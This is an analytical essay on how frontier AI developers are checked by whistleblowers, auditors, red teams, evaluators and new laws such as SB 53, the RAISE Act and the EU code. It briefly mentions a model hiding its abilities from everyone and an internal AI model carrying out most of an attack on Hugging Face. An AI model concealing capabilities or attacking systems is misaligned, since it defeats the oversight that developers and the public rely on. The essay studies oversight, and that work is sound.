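Even an honest auditor with good access may not know where to look. In corporate fraud, other people often notice the problem first. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all reported cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and concluded that detection depends on many groups, including employees, journalists and industry regulators. According to a 2007 version of the paper, employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, revealed only 6 percent.

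The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. Tips led to the detection of 43 percent, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that 55 percent of the tips came from employees, and that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, which implies that internal audits uncovered roughly 15 percent. External audits caught only 3.0 percent of the 1,438 cases in an earlier edition, while 7.0 percent came to light by accident, according to The American Genius.

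These shares make external auditors look less useful than they are. The ACFE credits whoever detects a fraud first, and half of the frauds in the 2026 report were detected within 12 months, often before a yearly audit could have found them. External auditors mainly check financial statements, but only 6 percent of the 2026 cases involved false ones, while 90 percent involved theft or misuse of a company's resources. Auditors did better in Dyck and colleagues' sample of large corporate frauds. The figures also leave out undiscovered frauds and any that audits deterred.

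The research still gives a good reason to add whistleblowers to formal checks. Auditors rely heavily on what a developer has recorded and is willing to show them. An employee may know about a dangerous result that nobody logged, or a safeguard that someone turned off for one customer. If the employee reports it, auditors can establish whether it is true.

But employees can only report what they notice and understand. If a model hides its abilities from everyone, no one can report them. Staff may also see evidence without understanding it, as OpenAI's staff did with an early clue to the Hugging Face attack.

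Employees also have good reasons to stay silent. Dyck and colleagues found that employees generally seemed to lose by speaking up, according to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010). The exception was fraud against the government, because American law lets people who bring evidence of it share the money recovered. In the 2007 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. AI employees who own shares in their company may need an even stronger incentive, since exposing a serious problem could lower the value of those shares.

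A safe way to report problems may help too. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* says that in the ACFE's 2026 data, the median loss per fraud was $85,000 at organizations with both a reporting channel and fraud training, and $175,000 at those with neither. Organizations with both may also be better run in other ways, so the channel and training probably don't account for the whole difference.

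### Protecting researchers from the companies they test

Researchers may have to break a developer's terms of use to test its monitoring from ordinary accounts. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which would protect people doing good-faith research and auditing from punishment if they follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone suffers harm and nobody is legally responsible.

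People planning to misuse a model could claim to be researchers. Developers could require researchers to register first, but they would then know which accounts to treat differently, so the tests would no longer be realistic. Researchers could instead register their plans with an independent body that would reveal those plans only if the developer complained. This would still not help people who had signed a contract not to publish, unless the law also limited what such contracts could forbid.

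### Who should pay and oversee AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on the findings, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same company. They compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead. They did not choose between these options because there was so little evidence, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year.

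Each source of funding has problems. Insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately, but mainly for losses they would have to cover, so they might focus less on a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for than on a stream of ordinary claims. A levy would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much auditing each company needed, and the companies paying the levy would have a reason to lobby for less.

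The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An audit firm that earned all its fees in equal shares from the six companies that have agreed to hire external auditors would get about 17 percent from each. The firm could fall below the limit by taking on other kinds of work, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

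Their other main proposal is an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An equivalent for AI could set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and decertify those who did it badly. It could also re-check a random sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

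The fraud research offers some support for this idea. In Dyck and colleagues' 2007 version, people whose job included detecting fraud revealed 35 percent of the cases before Sarbanes–Oxley and slightly more than half afterwards. But the law made many changes besides creating the board, and the scandals had probably made auditors more careful anyway.

An AI overseer would also need experts, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. Every expert the overseer hired would leave one fewer to carry out audits. The overseer might also require auditors to use methods that soon became outdated, so Brundage and colleagues want it to move as fast as the private sector.

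Strict oversight is of little use if auditors examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

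An overseer could make this worse by certifying that auditors had answered a trivial question correctly. If passing the audit also protected a company from lawsuits, the company would benefit even though the public had learned almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen their investigation when they found something unexpected, which METR was not free to do in the Hugging Face investigation.

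## Do developers act on what the checks find?

Finding a flaw protects people only if the developer acts on it. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that proving a claim false may change nothing. By late 2026, researchers had begun to count how often AI companies respond to outsiders' findings and keep their promises. These counts relied on public records, so they may miss much of what the companies did.

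### Warnings without a public response

The most direct count comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, November 2026). It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced AI models.

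The researchers classed 211 of these findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard, as AI developers define it in their own published safety frameworks. Using the developers' definitions makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

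They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings. To count, the company had to publicly document a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 percent.

Suppose an institute reports that a model gives dangerous biological advice when users write in a rare language. The company's response would count if it announced that it had retrained its classifier on that language because of the institute's report. It would not count if the company said only that it "continually strengthens its safeguards with outside experts", because that identifies neither a change nor a finding. It also would not count if the company announced the retraining without mentioning the report, even if the retraining had solved the problem.

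The researchers found little evidence that governments responded either. They documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### Does no record mean no fix?

Companies documented a response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 percent. That figure is the share of findings they acted on multiplied by the share of those actions they documented well enough to count. It could mean that companies acted on 90 percent of the findings and documented about 16 percent of those actions, or that they acted on 28 percent and documented half. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

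Some fixes probably went unrecorded. A company may keep quiet about a new safeguard to avoid helping attackers. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. A company that doesn't name its evaluators is unlikely to credit them with a fix. Companies also had less than four months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

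On the other hand, a documented response may not have worked, since the definition does not require anyone to test it. The 86 percent is therefore a poor measure of how diligent the companies are, but a much better measure of how much assurance outsiders have, because a fix they never hear about gives them no more reason to trust a model than no fix at all. The researchers concluded only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

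Companies can leave a better record of what they fix. The published reports on the WhatsApp audits, for example, listed which flaws Meta had fixed and which it had not.

### How other industries follow up

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently with formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. The comparison is a useful source of ideas, but it can't show how AI companies would behave under such rules.

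In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must by law publish a report on each of its inspections of audit firms. It issues more than 150 a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). But the Sarbanes–Oxley Act required the board to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm dealt with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

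A firm that fixes its quality controls in time leaves no public record of the problem. Outsiders can still be somewhat reassured by the lack of published criticism, because an independent body has checked the fix and would otherwise have published the criticism. An AI company's silence gives no such reassurance if nobody is responsible for checking.

This arrangement works only as long as the inspectors stay strict. The same post raises the possibility that the board or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it, is softening reports on the largest firms. If so, a run of good inspection results could reflect weaker inspections instead of better audits.

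### Scoring the White House commitments

Other researchers started from companies' promises instead of evaluators' findings. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on topics including red teaming, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

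The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. A company earned a point if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

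The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, but two people handing out points at random, at the average rate, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blamed many of the disagreements on vague wording. For instance, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what that required.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple was last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average score was about 53 percent. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

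| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Bounties and other outside reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest average, for watermarking, is misleading because eight companies received all four points without doing anything, as they made no models that produced images, video or sound. Those four points are 13.3 percent of the maximum overall score, which is as much as Apple received in total.

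The lowest average, for the security of model weights, is uncertain for a different reason. The abstract gives it as 17 percent and the results section as 22.9 percent, though it is the lowest with either figure. The figures differ because of Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table but appears in the text among the companies that scored zero.

The companies also did badly on two of the five tools. Half scored zero on bounties and outside reporting, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered all the risks named in the commitments.

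### What public documents can verify

A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to reveal every detail of how they protect their model weights. But Wang and colleagues argued that every indicator in that area had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

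A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Anyone can confirm that a bounty exists by reading its terms, or that a company reports its models' limitations by reading the report. But if a company says that only certain employees can reach the model weights, an auditor would need access logs to check the claim, and might also try to get in. Public documents are therefore weak evidence about internal actions, which include most of the red teaming and security work.

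Researchers can still catch inflated claims by reading them closely. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it was keeping its promise, but it got no point because it did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but not for sharing information, since they counted only information shared beyond what was already public.

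Nobody appears to have scored the companies on the same 30 indicators since, so the results describe the end of 2024. Newer assessments use different measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the quality of companies' written safety policies, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on its own criteria and describes their frameworks as having "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. These judgments of policy quality don't show whether companies follow their policies.

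### From a finding to assurance

Five steps turn a finding into something outsiders can rely on. Each tool helps with at least one step, but none can make a developer fix the problem.

| Step | What supplies it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Red teams, bounties and auditors find the flaw; an audit trail records when the developer learned of it | The developer can say that it never knew |
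| Deadline | The bounty's rules, the auditor's contract or the law | The report waits indefinitely |
| Fix | The developer; its audit trail shows what changed | The flaw remains |
| Retest | An auditor or a second red team; a bounty that stays open | A repair that doesn't work looks like one that does |
| Publication | The auditor's report; remote attestation shows that the repaired version is running | Outsiders can't tell whether anything happened |

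The retest has to go beyond the original attack, because a developer could block only the exact prompt that a tester reported. The tester should also try, say, 50 different versions of it. If all 50 fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent by the rule of three, which assumes that the versions are independent.

It also matters which part of the system the developer repaired. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards. If a company removes dangerous knowledge from a model, its score should fall in both tests. If it instead adds a filter, only the second score will fall, and the danger will return if someone steals the model or turns off the filter.

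Publication of findings often depends on the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause can let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, leaving only a statement that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but they also make bad results the least likely to be published. The four companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, however, let METR publish it without their approval.

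Publication may also encourage repairs, but the evidence is ambiguous. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports on flaws that researchers at the firm Alt Security found in software built on a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the researchers had identified publicly, while many of the dozens they had reported privately still had no fix. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, but researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, which would produce the same pattern.

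### Project Glasswing's backlog

Even people willing to fix flaws can fall behind when AI finds flaws faster than they can deal with them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read, for flaws. It reports these to the maintainers and tracks the reports on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

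| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched reports tripled between the two dates, even though the share of reports patched doubled. The total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

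The reported flaws are only a small part of what the models found. By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2 percent of those to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 other findings without this independent check, so the maintainers had to identify any false alarms themselves.

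Maintainers also tended to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated by early September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). If the maintainers are right, Claude's ratings are less useful for deciding which flaws to fix first.

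Alongside the totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger containing a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This partly answers Schneier's complaint in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. But the hashes don't prove when Anthropic found a flaw, because the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes.

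The ledger also doesn't show clearly how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed, about a third of the dashboard's 629. The ledger withholds some details until a disclosure deadline passes, which may explain part of the gap. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is not a neutral critic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. It adds that Glasswing's partners also fix flaws in their own software without announcing them, and that those repairs never appear in the ledger.

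Unlike most open-source maintainers, AI developers have paid staff and control the systems they need to repair. They could still borrow the idea of a public ledger for flaws in their own models. The ledger could show when an outsider reported each flaw, when the company fixed it and who retested it. It could keep the attack method secret by publishing only a hash of it. Researchers could then count fixes instead of guessing how many went unannounced.

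## Which combinations do laws and agreements require?

Until recently, developers mostly decided which outside checks to accept and which findings to act on. Governments are starting to make some of these decisions. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. Developers that offer such models in Europe can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

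| Instrument | Checks it requires | Who chooses the outside assessor | Access it guarantees | What becomes public | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, an internal review team, an external auditor, a board committee | The company | None specified | Nothing required | The board committee makes sure the company fixes it |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | The company, if it wants one | None | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
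| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The company, if it wants one | None | Much the same as SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | The company arranges the audit | The Act sets access requirements | The framework, model reports and audit information | Publication can expose it |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, but backed by law) | Internal and external model tests, security tests, documentation | The company; the European Commission can also appoint experts | "Adequate" access for outside evaluators | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

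### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page accord on 29 September. On the same day, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which explains the document's name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers that each company agreed to:

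1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

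The second and third layers are redundant checks, because the internal team and the auditor examine the same claim. How much the auditor adds depends on whether it runs separate tests or mainly reads the internal team's results. The accord leaves that choice to the company and the auditor.

Neither layer covers whether the controls are good enough. Suppose a company intends its biology filter to block 80 percent of dangerous requests, and it blocks 81 percent. The internal team and the auditor could both approve the filter because it works as intended, even though it lets through 19 percent of dangerous requests. The two layers would therefore not make it easier to check OpenAI's promise to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

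The accord does create one valuable link, between the auditor and the board. An auditor who finds a problem can report it to directors instead of relying on the executives who want to release the model. But those directors may have limited power. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, controls most of the company's shareholder votes and could replace the members of its committee. The signatories also expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but none of the layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.

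The accord also includes no means of enforcement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as able to deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might be the natural agency to pursue a company that exaggerated what its auditor had checked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open turning the four layers into law.

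### A deadline for hiring, but none for auditing

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan lists the commitments that the White House published that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

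The accord sets a December deadline for signing a contract but no date for the audit itself. A company could comply by signing a contract on December 31 for a three-week review of one model, which would be at the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. OpenAI might not have to do anything new, because it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

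The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors might use. This could work well if the auditors help expose weak standards before the companies adopt them, but an auditor who helps write a standard is then partly judging their own work. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on shared standards and best practices, which might narrow the differences.

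### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 is binding but requires no audit. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

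All developers of these models must publish a report before they deploy a new one. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report summarizes risk assessments and describes the role of any third-party evaluators. A developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which must cover the risks of models they use only internally. This coverage is important because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

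Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The law requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. This creates a small audit trail that investigators could later examine, but it preserves only what the developer removed from its published documents, not the underlying test logs.

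SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. An employee could report a missing test result to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law. But the state has no routine right to inspect the developer's records or test its models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A specialist office might notice a vague or implausible framework sooner than a prosecutor with many other responsibilities. Like SB 53, the Act does not require developers to use an outside auditor.

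### Trust, then verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. In the meantime, government bodies are meant to check the companies' claims.

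The report identifies several choices that will determine how well this works, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the level of detail matters. If California had required OpenAI to define exactly when its safeguards against misbehaviour applied, the company and The Midas Project could not have read the framework in two ways. They would still have disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy, so even with more detailed frameworks, somebody has to test whether companies keep their promises.

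Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The second recommendation seems well founded, since California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much faster than the law was designed for.

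The author list shows how small this field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. A fourth contributor works at Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models. These jobs don't make their recommendations wrong, and regulators need people with such experience. But a state that wants assessors with no ties to the companies will have few to choose from.

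### Three states prepare for audits

Lawmakers in three states went further in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of these measures, so it is partly describing its own work.

Of the three states' measures, only Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires audits of frontier developers. An independent third party must conduct them every year, and the Act includes requirements on access, retention and publication. It also requires a published safety framework and model reports like California's. The auditor therefore has a written promise to check, and the public can learn something about the result. However, a developer could release and retire several models between audits.

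California has started with rules for AI auditors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards for "independent verification organizations", which check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither measure requires developers to hire an auditor or verification organization. A specialist quoted by CIO Dive called California's approach a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

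In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law. If the commission does both on time, legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Illinois requires audits, California is working out who may perform them and to what standard, and Virginia is considering licences. An Illinois auditor could use California's standards once they exist, but nothing obliges Illinois to accept them. For now, the coalition considers only one framework for managing AI risk to be generally recognized, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary, and the agency is updating it.

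### Europe's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators the clearest rights. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act is binding, and a developer that doesn't follow the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

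Developers that sign this chapter agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They also agree that, after release, they will give some outside evaluators free access to the models' most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought. They promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. These terms address several of the conflicts between tools.

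The requirement for outside testing has two large exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if a genuine search fails to find a qualified evaluator. The first saves effort on minor updates, but the developer initially judges whether the models are similar. The second weakens the requirement when evaluators are scarce, though a shortage might also be a reason to delay a release.

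The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so and demand technical access, including to source code. American officials lack this power under the state laws. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026. A developer that chose a lenient evaluator would therefore run some risk of the Commission sending a stricter one. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, although those were random and frequent, while the Commission has to decide to open an evaluation.

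### The tools that remain optional

Most of these instruments include outside audits, at least as an option, but they cover the other tools much less. The accord and SB 53 don't require a bounty. The EU code lists bounties only as one way to test the security of systems that the public can reach. The accord's internal team comes closest to a red team, but its job is to check that controls are working, which it could do by reading reports without attacking the model.

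The gaps are easier to see with the promise about biological weapons. The accord's auditor and the EU's evaluators could help establish that the tests were sound, and the accord's requirement to monitor models during deployment could help show that the safeguards are still on. But neither the accord, SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to use tamper-evident logs or remote attestation, so outsiders still depend largely on the developer's word that the records are complete and that customers get the model an auditor tested.

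Giving auditors a right to see internal test records would connect the tools with very little extra effort. An auditor can't judge whether monitoring works without seeing what it detected, so the accord seems to imply some access. But it doesn't specify any, and a company could offer only a summary. The contracts that companies sign by 31 December could fill this gap with one clause that lets the auditor read the results of every test the company ran before a release, including those it left out of its published report. The auditor could then compare these tests with records of computing power to look for missing ones.

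### Should audits be mandatory?

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Lawfare, Newsom shared the bill's aims but objected that it would impose a blanket restriction and didn't suit the pace of technological change. He then convened a group of experts, whose report helped shape SB 53.

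That report also contained an argument for outside checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes its warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient", for which the experts gave the example of tobacco companies distorting the public's understanding of the evidence. The advocacy group concluded that without strong third-party verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This objection is persuasive because, although anyone can see the violation when a company publishes no framework, the Attorney General may never find out that a company is quietly ignoring a good one unless an employee speaks up.

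A law that requires AI audits without saying who checks the auditors would repeat the arrangement that failed at Enron. Arthur Andersen had strong reasons to protect its reputation but still approved the energy company's accounts. Supporters of mandatory audits often point to accounting, and the Transparency Coalition notes that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm, as happened to Andersen. The case is at least as good evidence that this risk doesn't reliably keep auditors honest.

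There may also be too few qualified people. If ten developers each needed a full-time team of 20, their audits would occupy 200 of the few hundred specialists in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. If a law suddenly required audits, firms could hire people who can complete a checklist but can't get dangerous answers from a model. But few people will train for a profession that has no customers, and a legal requirement announced well in advance would give more people a reason to train.

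Some critics think audits distract from stronger measures. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability could make developers take audits more seriously, since an ignored warning would be damaging evidence in court. But it might also make them less willing to put problems in writing, which is a good reason to require records by law as well.

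### Who counts as an auditor?

Audit firms have also criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a company design its controls and then give those controls a favourable report. It could also agree to examine so little that customers would mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work.

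Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. Such rules could also exclude non-profits such as METR, which have done much of the deepest technical work without the credentials of an accounting firm. Desai acknowledges that neither group is automatically qualified for everything, since technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. This suggests licensing teams with both kinds of expertise, instead of requiring every organization to have the credentials of an audit firm.

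Judging by its existing products, the profession still has far to go. Desai praises a new service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests are clearly better than yearly ones, but they are still slow for a system whose developer can change a filter in an afternoon.

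Strict entry rules also risk regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct AI audits in California. If officials define an audit broadly, a university group that tests a model without the developer's permission might need to register, and developers and established audit firms would have an interest in making that difficult. A narrower definition, covering only paid assessments that a developer presents as independent, would protect customers without silencing critics. Desai raises a related worry that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. SB 53 largely avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest companies.

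### Proposals for a national system

OpenAI has backed a federal bill on frontier AI, but the bill looks unlikely to pass. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

A federal law could also reduce the number of checks. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. If they succeeded and adopted SB 53 as the national standard, developers across the country would have to publish safety frameworks, but Illinois would lose its yearly audits. A comparison of federal proposals therefore needs to cover the state requirements they would remove as well as the requirements they would add.

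Another proposal is an industry standards body modelled on self-regulation in American finance. The best-known self-regulator there, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private organization that writes rules for securities brokers, inspects them and punishes violators. The industry funds it and supplies much of its expertise. An AI equivalent could update its tests faster than a legislature could amend a law, and could pay auditors from a common fund so that no developer hired its own.

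However, FINRA's authority depends on the law, which generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join and requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve most of FINRA's rules. Any company can stop attending the six signatories' regular meetings, and no regulator reviews what the others agree. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, but an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could still release its next model immediately.
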